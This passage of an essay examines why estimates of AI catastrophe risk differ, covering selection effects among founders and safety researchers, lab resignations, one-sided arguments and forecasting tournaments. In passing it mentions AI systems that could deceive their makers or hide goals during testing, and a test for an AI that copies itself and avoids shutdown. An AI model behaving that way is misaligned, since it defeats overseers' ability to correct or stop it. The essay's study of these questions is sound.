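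In their model, the project has a true value V*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N people estimates that value with an independent random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If the project is harmful, the chance that any one person mistakes it for a good idea is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

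Suppose the true value is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Nobody in the model is greedy, and they are as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

The same mechanism lowers the average risk estimate among founders. The ten people in the earlier example gave estimates from 1 to 50 per cent, with a mean of 12.6. If each were willing to start an AI company only when they put the risk at 1 per cent or less, only the two who put it at 1 per cent would become founders.

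A careful person can correct for this by asking what it would mean if everyone else had considered the project and declined. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if four people could act, each should go ahead only when their own estimate of the project's value is at least 1, rather than whenever it is above zero. The discussion of *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* centers on the same point, since the people in the basic model learn nothing from other people's inaction. Real founders could learn from it, but others may have failed to act only because they couldn't raise the money.

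*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. The model offers some support, because if several people could each start a beneficial project, one or two overcautious ones can't prevent it. The curse can also favour pessimists when every member of a group has a veto, since the one who most overrates the danger can block something good.

Not all AI companies fit the basic model, because some founders rate the danger high and build anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. That account comes from several former employees, some of whom said personal conflict between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei, who now runs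 Anthropic, also played a part.

For founders like these, the choice depends on whether they think the risk is lower if their own company leads than if others do. Someone who puts the risk at 28 per cent if their own company leads and 30 per cent if others do has a reason to build, while a far less worried person who puts those figures at 3 and 2 per cent has a reason not to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argued in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that nobody can justify trying to build superintelligence except on the ground that others may build it regardless.

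The curse still applies to this argument, but a different mistake matters. If many groups ask whether their own entry would make the race safer, those that most overestimate their good influence are the most likely to enter. Carlsmith had heard concerns that Anthropic was overconfident about how far it would put safety before commercial incentives, and found them hard to assess from outside. He thought the company did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he would have liked.

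### Do only worried people become safety researchers?

Some people choose a career in AI safety without thinking the risk is high. In Bensinger's survey, eight of the 19 researchers at leading organisations answered the question about safety research with 10 per cent or less. Someone who sees a 2 per cent chance of human extinction can easily consider it the most important problem to work on. Sceptics often attribute the field's high average to who entered it, but they overstate their case when they argue that only people who already think the risk is high would join. Most of the AI researchers who put the risk at 5 per cent or more work on something else, so a high estimate isn't enough to bring people into the field either.

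People who worry about AI risk are almost certainly more likely to join the field of AI safety. The usual reply to sceptics who point this out is that the same sorting lowers the estimates of the people they compare safety researchers with. A forecaster who came to believe that AI might well kill everyone would have a strong reason to stop forecasting elections and start working on AI, so the forecasters who stayed would be the less worried ones.

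This reply is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is too small to explain much of the gap between medians. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the median was 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts. Suppose there were once 100 forecasters and the ten most worried left for safety work. The median would fall from between the 50th and 51st lowest estimates to between the 45th and 46th, which would probably be a small change. For it to fall to the estimate a quarter of the way up the original list, the entire more worried half would have to leave. Forecasting is also a sideline for many people, so a worried forecaster can move into AI safety and still enter tournaments.

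Means are more sensitive than medians to the departure of a few people with high estimates. If 90 of 100 forecasters put the risk at 0.5 per cent and the other ten put it at 30 per cent, the mean is 3.45 per cent. If those ten leave, it falls to 0.5 per cent.

### Three people who moved

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for about seven years, where he led a team investigating how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He then went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, and he wanted to see firsthand an industry he had been writing about from a distance. He also thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity's entire future.

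Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, his impression was that he was substantially more worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) than the median person there, among both leaders and staff. A company can therefore hire people who are more worried than most of its staff. But Carlsmith had also considered and rejected several arguments that keep worried people out of AI companies: that the companies do more harm than good, that people who want to slow AI down should work from outside, and that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Somebody with the same risk estimate who accepted any of these might have stayed away. One reader commented that his essay read as a full justification for not taking the job.

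Carlsmith worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber and that working there would distort his views. He planned to keep talking to people with other perspectives, but he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. He left a clearer record than most people who change jobs, because he had published his main views on AI before he joined, and anyone can compare them with what he writes later.

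Daniel Kokotajlo moved in the other direction. He had worked at AI Impacts and another research nonprofit before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so his concern about AI predated the job. He resigned in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and refused to sign an exit contract that would have limited his criticism of it. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. His move leaves the average risk estimate lower at OpenAI and higher among nonprofits than if he had stayed.

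Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help them justify pressing ahead. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

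People can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to stay. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger was still on the staff. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, counted two current employees who had responded in agreement. Kokotajlo and Coxon both gave reasons for resigning that concerned how companies would behave, so their resignations are better evidence of how far they trusted their employers than of how large their risk estimates were.

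### From a research group to 5,000 staff

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. By November 2026, when it went public, it had more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

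Growth on this scale can change a company's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the first 100 employees had a mean risk estimate of 30 per cent and the next 4,900 had a mean of 8 per cent. The overall mean would fall from 30 per cent to about 8.4 per cent, even if all of the first 100 stayed and kept their views. An outsider might conclude that money had made employees less worried about the danger, when the new arrivals could account for the whole drop.

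Later recruits also have more reasons to apply. In 2021 Anthropic was a new company whose founders had left OpenAI largely over safety. By 2026 it was famous and worth about a trillion dollars, which appeals to many people who have never thought much about extinction. Schneider's model predicts that staff grow more alike over time, but Jackson and Chung describe competing pressures towards similarity and variety, and rapid hiring probably favours variety. Carlsmith's impression that he was more worried than the median Anthropic employee is consistent with this, though he is only one person and hadn't yet started work there.

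Some safety researchers outside Anthropic have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If people who hold that view stop applying, Anthropic will lose some of the most worried candidates before it can interview them.

### What resignations leave out

A few well-publicised resignations can't show how worried a company's staff are. In a company of 5,000 people, some are likely to hold extreme views whatever the truth is. If each had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of overrating the danger so badly that they quit in public, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92 per cent. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real. A steady stream of resignations by people with access to different information would be stronger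 evidence.

Reporters also don't hear about every kind of exit. An employee who leaves because colleagues seem too gloomy has no dramatic warning to offer, and most people change jobs for reasons unrelated to extinction. Carlsmith expected that if he ever left Anthropic, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. Counting only the people who leave in alarm makes it look as though attrition always removes worried people.

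Resignations change the average view of those who stay more in a small group than in a large one. Suppose ten people who put the risk at 70 per cent leave a company of 5,000 whose mean estimate is 10 per cent. The company's mean falls only to 9.9 per cent. If all ten came from a safety team of 50 with a mean of 30 per cent, the team's mean falls to 20 per cent, so the group that advises the company on its most dangerous systems is noticeably less worried on average.

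## Does hearing mostly one side of the argument distort risk estimates?

People who join AI safety mostly hear arguments that the danger is large. That could raise their risk estimates even if equally good arguments existed on the other side. In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued that something like this had happened. He put the chance of disaster at about 10 per cent but distrusted estimates such as 80 per cent by 2070. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments that it isn't.

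One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared the situation to Christian apologetics, the defence of the faith by argument. Far more people work full-time as apologists than as their opponents, so a fair-minded outsider will find that the apologists have a reply to every common objection and that most objectors have never heard the replies. The forecaster granted that a view defended this way can still be true, since defenders of evolution compiled similar replies to creationists and were right. But winning most of the arguments is weak evidence for a view when nearly everyone who argues about it full-time already holds it.

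Sceptics have little reason to join the field, and the forecaster worried about the neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy specialists who hear the case for AI risk and move on to other things. If pressed today, they would probably give weak reasons that the safety community could answer well. If they spent years developing those objections, they might make a much stronger case.

### Eight arguments for and two against

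A simple model shows how much the imbalance could matter. Suppose that exactly twenty arguments bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, ten on each side. They are independent and equally strong, so each argument for catastrophe doubles the odds and each argument against it halves them. Someone who starts at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, hears eight arguments for and two against and treats them as the whole debate. The odds are multiplied by

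2^8 × (1/2)^2 = 2^6 = 64

and become 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent. Someone who knows all twenty arguments stays at 10 per cent, because the two sides cancel out.

| Arguments heard | Odds multiplied by | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for, 2 against | 64 | 88% |
| 6 for, 4 against | 4 | 31% |
| 10 for, 10 against | 1 | 10% |
| 4 for, 6 against | 1/4 | 2.7% |
| 2 for, 8 against | 1/64 | 0.17% |

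The people in the top and bottom rows started with the same estimate, live in the same world and weighed the arguments they heard correctly, yet their final estimates differ by a factor of about 500.

Real arguments often overlap, and counting them as independent is a separate error. A newcomer may hear that AI systems could deceive their makers, that they could hide their goals during testing, and that they could behave well until they are powerful. These sound like three arguments but rest on much the same reasoning. If the eight arguments for catastrophe amounted to only three independent ones, the newcomer should have doubled the odds just once overall and ended at 18 per cent, even without knowing that any arguments were missing.

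### Bensinger's replies

Sempere remarked that Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, had no counterpart at a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". In a long reply, Bensinger said he thought this kind of selection was real but minor.

He argued that the search for arguments has diminishing returns, so a tenfold imbalance of effort between finding reasons to worry and finding reasons to relax matters much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth. That is true if the smaller search has also been extensive. Suppose each side has ten arguments to find, and each year of one researcher's work on a side has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given one. A hundred years of work on one side will almost certainly find all ten, while ten years on the other will find six or seven. The three or four missing arguments are enough to move someone's risk estimate from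 10 per cent to between 47 and 64 per cent. If both sides had done ten times as much work, the ratio of effort would be the same but almost no arguments would be missing.

So Bensinger's reply depends on how much serious work sceptics have done. He thought that people may have put more total effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that most of this effort produced shallow points of the kind that win casual conversations. If he was right, some of the deeper objections may still be undiscovered.

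Bensinger also argued that people can check arguments for themselves. People had debated the subject for decades and both sides had advocates, so he thought a reader could usually make up for a one-sided education with a few extra minutes of searching. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the case for AI risk without reading it. It works less well for objections that nobody has written down, because searching won't find them.

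His last reply was that the wider culture is biased in the opposite direction. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on existential risk, and he thought they had financial and social reasons to argue that their field is safe. Academics had reason to ignore the subject because it was hard to publish on in leading journals. He guessed that intellectual circles produced more arguments against AI risk than for it. But this doesn't correct the estimate of someone who spends every day inside the safety community. If one group hears eight arguments for and two against, and another hears the reverse, almost nobody hears a balanced set even though the totals are equal.

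### Moving to the Bay Area

Sempere noticed that people's estimates tend to rise when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, and he took this as a sign of social pressure. He suspected that leaders there treated belief in high risk as a mark of being rational, which gave newcomers a reason to be persuaded. He also argued that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to new ideas, whether or not the ideas are true.

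Sempere had seen this at a rationality camp for young people, which a nonprofit called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had run until 2019. He quoted a CFAR co-founder, who had since left the organization, as saying that its workshops had a partly hidden aim of making people afraid of AI risk. Bensinger had attended two of the workshops, and neither had seemed dishonest to him. A camp instructor told Sempere that the camp had tried to reduce such problems since separating from CFAR.

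Bensinger agreed that there was some social pressure but thought people outside the community faced more of it. The idea of AI overthrowing humanity had always sounded strange to him, like science fiction, and he had needed time and company to think about it properly. On this account, estimates rise in the Bay Area because people can discuss the subject there without embarrassment.

Nobody has published figures on these moves, so the evidence for the pattern is anecdotal. People who move there may already have been growing more worried, and once there they meet staff from AI companies who may tell them something new. Following the people who leave would help, because those persuaded by arguments or facts should keep most of their higher estimate after moving away, while those who were fitting in should drift back down.

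### Why sceptics' objections look weak

Believers often tell sceptics that they haven't engaged with the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces Philip Trammell's explanation of why this can be accurate and still mislead. People who find the first round of arguments unconvincing lose interest, so only the rest hear the second round, and the same happens in later rounds. After several rounds, most people who know the subject well believe the claim, because the unconvinced have dropped out.

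Suppose the case for some claim has five steps, and at each step a random 30 per cent of listeners reject it and stop listening. Of 1,000 people who start, about 240 reach the last step and 168 accept it. The believers can then say that 70 per cent of those who heard the whole case agree with them. They can also tell any sceptic that 70 per cent of the people who considered the disputed step accepted it. Both statements are true, but if all 1,000 had listened to the end, only 168 would have accepted every step.

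In the comments, Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, said the same experience had raised his own concern. He had held back for years because he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. Then he read the critics and found that many didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies count in favour of an argument, but only a little, because the strongest potential critics may have left before writing anything.

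### What a reader can infer from filtered evidence

A reader who discovers that somebody has filtered the evidence may be tempted to ignore it. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* explains why the right response depends on how the filter works. A coin is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the chance of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything, and it is easy to work out three cases:

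- If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results, the report multiplies the odds by eight and the chance is 89 per cent.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is about 6 per cent.
- If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report, the chance is about 59 per cent, because a coin of either kind will usually produce three.

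A campaigner who always presents the best few arguments is like the speaker in the last case. The listener learns mainly that a few good arguments exist, which would often be true even if the conclusion were false. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Bottom Line* compares someone who weighs the evidence and then writes down a conclusion with a hired arguer who writes the conclusion before looking, and whose conclusion therefore shows only who paid more.

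dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replied that making a convincing case is hard, and harder still for a false claim. Suppose a skilled advocate could make a convincing case for 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. Hearing a convincing case should then raise a listener's estimate from 10 per cent to about 14, which is far short of 88 but is still a rise.

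Bensinger denied that MIRI had settled on its conclusion before finding arguments for it. The organisation began by aiming to build advanced AI as fast as possible, but within a few years Yudkowsky decided that this was dangerous. By Bensinger's account, Yudkowsky had assumed that advanced AI would turn out well and became worried after examining that assumption. If so, MIRI's founders didn't start from the conclusion it now defends, but this is weaker evidence about people who joined later because of MIRI's concern.

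In a model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds is bad for the product. Suppose furnaces vary in quality from 1 to 10 and every seller can prove how good theirs is. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would expect a 5.5, so anyone selling a 6 or better would offer proof. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's furnace to be a 3 on average, so the sellers of 4s and 5s would offer proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller of the worst furnace stays silent, and buyers can then infer its quality.

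If unravelling applied to AI risk, one-sided advocates would do little harm, since readers would assume that any missing argument went against the speaker. But readers can take this assumption too far. In the example of twenty arguments, somebody who heard eight for and two against, and assumed that the other ten were all against, would lower their estimate to 0.7 per cent, when the right answer was 10 per cent.

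*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that unravelling also fails when the audience doesn't know how much the speaker knows. A furnace seller who offers no proof is probably hiding something, but a safety researcher who mentions no counterarguments may never have seen any. Sempere's complaint was mostly about arguments that nobody had looked for, and a reader can't tell from a researcher's silence whether such arguments exist.

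Even in simple cases, people don't infer enough from the fact that someone has withheld information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants chose whether to disclose private information to others. They disclosed what was favourable and withheld what was not, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who estimate the risk of human extinction from AI get no such feedback on their estimates.

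Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates isn't generally enough to fill the gaps in what people hear when the person deciding is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It works better when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. One condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that whatever the truth is, somebody must want it known. If the risk is 80 per cent, MIRI wants people to know, and if it is practically zero, AI companies do, but it is less clear who would devote a career to showing that it is 3 per cent.

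### Experiments on one-sided evidence

Psychologists have tested what people do when they know they are hearing one side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore that had him arrested after he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students acted as jurors, read both sides and voted. The others read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors would favour the plaintiff.

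The researchers made the task as easy as they could. They repeatedly told the students that the jurors had seen both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, and most were easy to guess. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors playing the lawyers speak for nearly four minutes a side. The table gives the average prediction in each experiment.

| Jurors (out of 20) expected to favour the plaintiff | Saw plaintiff's side only | Saw both sides | Saw defendant's side only |
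|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Filmed arguments | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

Students who read only one side leaned towards it and were also more confident. Asked for a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number, they gave ranges 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for those who read both sides. Their extra confidence was not justified, since those who read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than the jurors, and those who read only the defendant's side did about as well.

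The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and small when the jury was nearly unanimous. It could therefore be large in debates about AI, where many thoughtful people find both sides persuasive. If one side's case is much weaker, missing it does less harm.

A small change to the procedure removed more than half of the bias. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side's arguments in each of two cases. Before making their predictions, half of the students rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Hearing the plaintiff's side instead of the defendant's changed the prediction by 7.1 votes in the group that skipped this step and by 2.7 in the group that did the rating. On average the students expected the other side to be only slightly weaker, so they had failed to think about its case rather than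 dismissed it.

These students had no stake in the disputes and spent a few minutes on each. An AI safety researcher may spend years on one side's arguments, which could make the effect larger, but also has years to look up the replies. The students were also predicting votes, not judging who was right. The experiments are good evidence that knowing you've heard only one side doesn't protect you from its influence, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many points that influence adds to anyone's risk estimate.

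Hearing a little of the other side may not help either. In *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) report four experiments on people who heard both sides of a dispute. As the title suggests, evidence against a position can make people more confident in it, which makes sense if they expected the other side to have a stronger case. A newcomer whose only exposure to scepticism is a weak newspaper column may become more worried about AI.

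AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the most direct test on AI risk, a set of informal polls of the American public. Respondents gave a risk estimate, read one argument that AI is dangerous, and then gave a second estimate. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them.

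Including the counterarguments seems to have reversed the direction of the average shift, which is consistent with Sempere's worry. But the shifts were small, with an average rise of about 1.3 per cent in the main poll, so a single argument did not come close to doubling people's odds on average. A decoy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, had much the same effect as the real ones. Some of the movement was probably noise, and AI Impacts itself called the polls small and scrappy.

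### When like-minded people talk

Discussion among people who already agree tends to make their views more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and split them by city into ten small groups. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and everyone recorded their opinions privately before and after. On all three subjects the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

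The participants answered privately, so they weren't just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. One explanation is that members of a like-minded group know different arguments for the same side and learn them from one another. Suppose five people each start at 10 per cent and know two arguments for catastrophe and one against, with no overlap between them. If each argument doubles or halves the odds, each person's estimate is 18 per cent. When they pool their arguments, they have ten for and five against, and all five move to 78 per cent. Nobody has pressured anybody, and each person has learned twelve new arguments, but they are wrong because there are five more arguments against catastrophe that none of them knew.

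The other main explanation is that people want to compare well with others in their group, so they shift towards the view the group admires. In a 1986 review, the psychologist Daniel Isenberg found evidence for both explanations and judged that sharing arguments had the stronger influence.

Sempere described something closer to social comparison. Carlsmith had estimated AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, and Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that this method produces figures that are too low. Sempere felt that his circle expected him to treat the matter as settled, when he would have preferred to give each view some weight. Bensinger agreed with Soares that multi-stage reasoning isn't reliable in general. But he thought it too strong to say that Soares had debunked the idea that a catastrophe would need several separate things to go wrong, and he praised Sempere for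 resisting that claim, if people around him were making it.

The Colorado study gives a reason to expect that safety researchers who talk mostly to one another will end up further from outsiders' views than they started, and that sceptics who talk mostly to one another will too. But the study measured political attitudes, which have no correct answer to check against, and group discussion can also improve judgement when members bring different evidence.

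### Counting the same source twice

Forgetting that people share sources can greatly inflate a risk estimate. Suppose four friends have read the same essay, which justifies doubling the odds. A newcomer who starts at 10 per cent, hears from all four and treats them as separate sources will multiply the odds by 16 and reach 64 per cent. The correct answer is about 18 per cent, because the odds should double only once. This error can occur even if each friend is honest and careful and doesn't know that the newcomer has spoken to the others.

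People fail to allow for repeated information even in very simple settings. Mayskaya (2017) describes an experiment with Li Song in which four people were connected in a circle, so that information could reach someone by more than one path or return to the person who had sent it. Participants appeared to make this mistake. Mayskaya and Song thought their behavior was partly reasonable, because participants who expected others to depart from the ideal rule had less reason to follow it themselves. The AI safety community is far larger, and its members read the same forums and the same few authors, so tracing an opinion to its source is much harder.

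Deference makes any distortion even harder to detect, because an estimate looks the same whether someone worked it out or adopted it from others. An 80,000 Hours staff member, replying to Sempere in a personal capacity, described deferring "at a discount". The staff member found the arguments of knowledgeable, worried people persuasive, but lowered those people's estimates because of concerns like Sempere's, and ended up near 5 per cent.

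That is a sensible way to treat testimony from a possibly biased group, but if many people do it, a survey will count the same judgement several times. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 40 per cent, and three friends halve that figure and report 20. A newcomer who asks all four hears estimates of at least 20 per cent, with a mean of 25, although only one of the four has studied the question. Asking people for their independent impressions, as Hinton gave his, would reduce the problem.

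The commenter from 80,000 Hours also noticed that discounting could reward exaggeration. If listeners halve the estimates they hear, a researcher who believes the risk is 20 per cent and wants to convince them of that has to say 40. Once listeners catch on and divide by four, the researcher has to say 80. An honest researcher who still says 20 then leaves them believing the risk is 5 per cent. Similarly, if people double AI companies' estimates because they expect reassurance, a spokesperson who believes the risk is 2 per cent has a reason to say 1.

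Another commenter accepted that the incentive might exist but saw no sign of people acting on it. Nobody has produced evidence that researchers inflate their estimates for this reason, and any who did would risk losing credibility with people who checked their reasoning. Listeners can avoid creating the incentive by discounting each person's estimate according to how that person argues, instead of discounting everyone in a group by the same fraction.

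### One-sidedness among company staff and sceptics

Staff at AI companies may also hear mostly one side of the argument. Bensinger thought machine learning researchers who want to sound moderate will admit to some minor risks or avoid the subject. A new engineer surrounded by such people could easily hear two arguments for expecting catastrophe and eight against. The resulting error would be as large as the one Sempere feared among safety researchers.

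Employees of a company like Anthropic, founded by people worried about AI, probably hear a good deal about the danger but may hear much less about whether the company should exist. This imbalance would mainly affect their view of how much safer the world is if their employer leads, and it could leave their overall risk estimate unchanged. Coxon, a former employee, complained that colleagues were too afraid of OpenAI and China, which fits this pattern but is one person's impression.

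When company staff agree with safety nonprofits, they may partly be repeating what they heard from the safety community. Sempere wanted to know what people conclude simply from working with the most advanced models, but he suspected that many of them had already absorbed the safety community's concerns. If so, their estimates rest partly on the same evidence as MIRI's, and anyone who treated the two as independent would count that evidence twice.

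Some sceptics may not know the research, as Field suggested, but others also see a one-sided selection of evidence. Someone whose friends share every example of an AI system failing at a trivial task, and none of the same system succeeding at a hard one, will underestimate what the technology can do.

Yudkowsky warned against using filtering as a reason to dismiss any argument one dislikes. Someone annoyed by an argument has usually taken a side already and knows that side's best points, so they are unlikely to be missing a counterargument that would cancel the new one. In the example of twenty arguments, a sceptic who knows two arguments for catastrophe and eight against estimates the risk at 0.17 per cent. If a safety campaigner then supplies a third argument for catastrophe that holds up when checked, the sceptic should double the odds, raising the estimate to about 0.35 per cent, however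 one-sided the campaigner is.

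## Do the two sides converge when they hear each other?

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because each side has heard different arguments, exchanging those arguments should bring their estimates closer together. In the example of twenty arguments, the people at 88 and 0.17 per cent would both return to 10 per cent once they learned the arguments they had missed. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI, and both times most of the disagreement remained.

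### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, among others. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that teams of superforecasters and subject experts would write explanations good enough to change other people's minds. Participants could win prizes for good written explanations. Rose Hadshar's account, written with the institute, describes four stages in which participants revised their forecasts and reasoning with their teams.

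The institute used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030 because it could not wait until as late as 2100 to pay forecasters. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest.

Participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning, according to Avital Morris, who also wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, although the organisers had expected the two groups to converge. The final median estimate was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting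 Existential Risks”* (2023).

The format may partly explain the lack of convergence. In the comments on that announcement, one participant recalled many conversations in which both people had changed their minds, but perhaps none in a slow comment thread. Another, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Of the experts, 51 per cent dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

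Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He thought many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that even a smart person might not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament's participants, nine of them superforecasters. All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had stood out for their reasoning. The team also recruited a "concerned" group of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The search for this group began with recommendations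 from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

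The sceptics got more exposure to the other side. The researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no comparable programme on the sceptics' arguments.

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
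| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the discussions seem to have caused little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three gave political reasons, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were paying more attention to AI than they had expected. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

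A sceptic at 0.12 per cent would have to multiply their odds by about 208 to reach the concerned group's 20 per cent. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so Alexander's objection doesn't explain this result. One-sided exposure, at least in its simplest form, also can't be the main reason these 22 people disagreed. Sempere's worry about undeveloped sceptical arguments is harder to test, because two groups can't exchange arguments that neither has.

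### What the best short-term question could settle

The project's main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and examined four more fully, for about an hour each.

One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

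That is less tiny than it sounds, because arithmetic limits how well any question can do on this measure. Suppose a concerned person at 20 per cent and a sceptic at 1 per cent both think a test has a 50 per cent chance of finding the dangerous ability. If it does, their estimates will rise to 30 and 1.9 per cent, and if it doesn't, they will fall to 10 and 0.1. The gap will be either 28.1 or 9.9 points, which averages 19, the same as today. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about what the test will find, or if the result might reverse which of them is more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes a related point, that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

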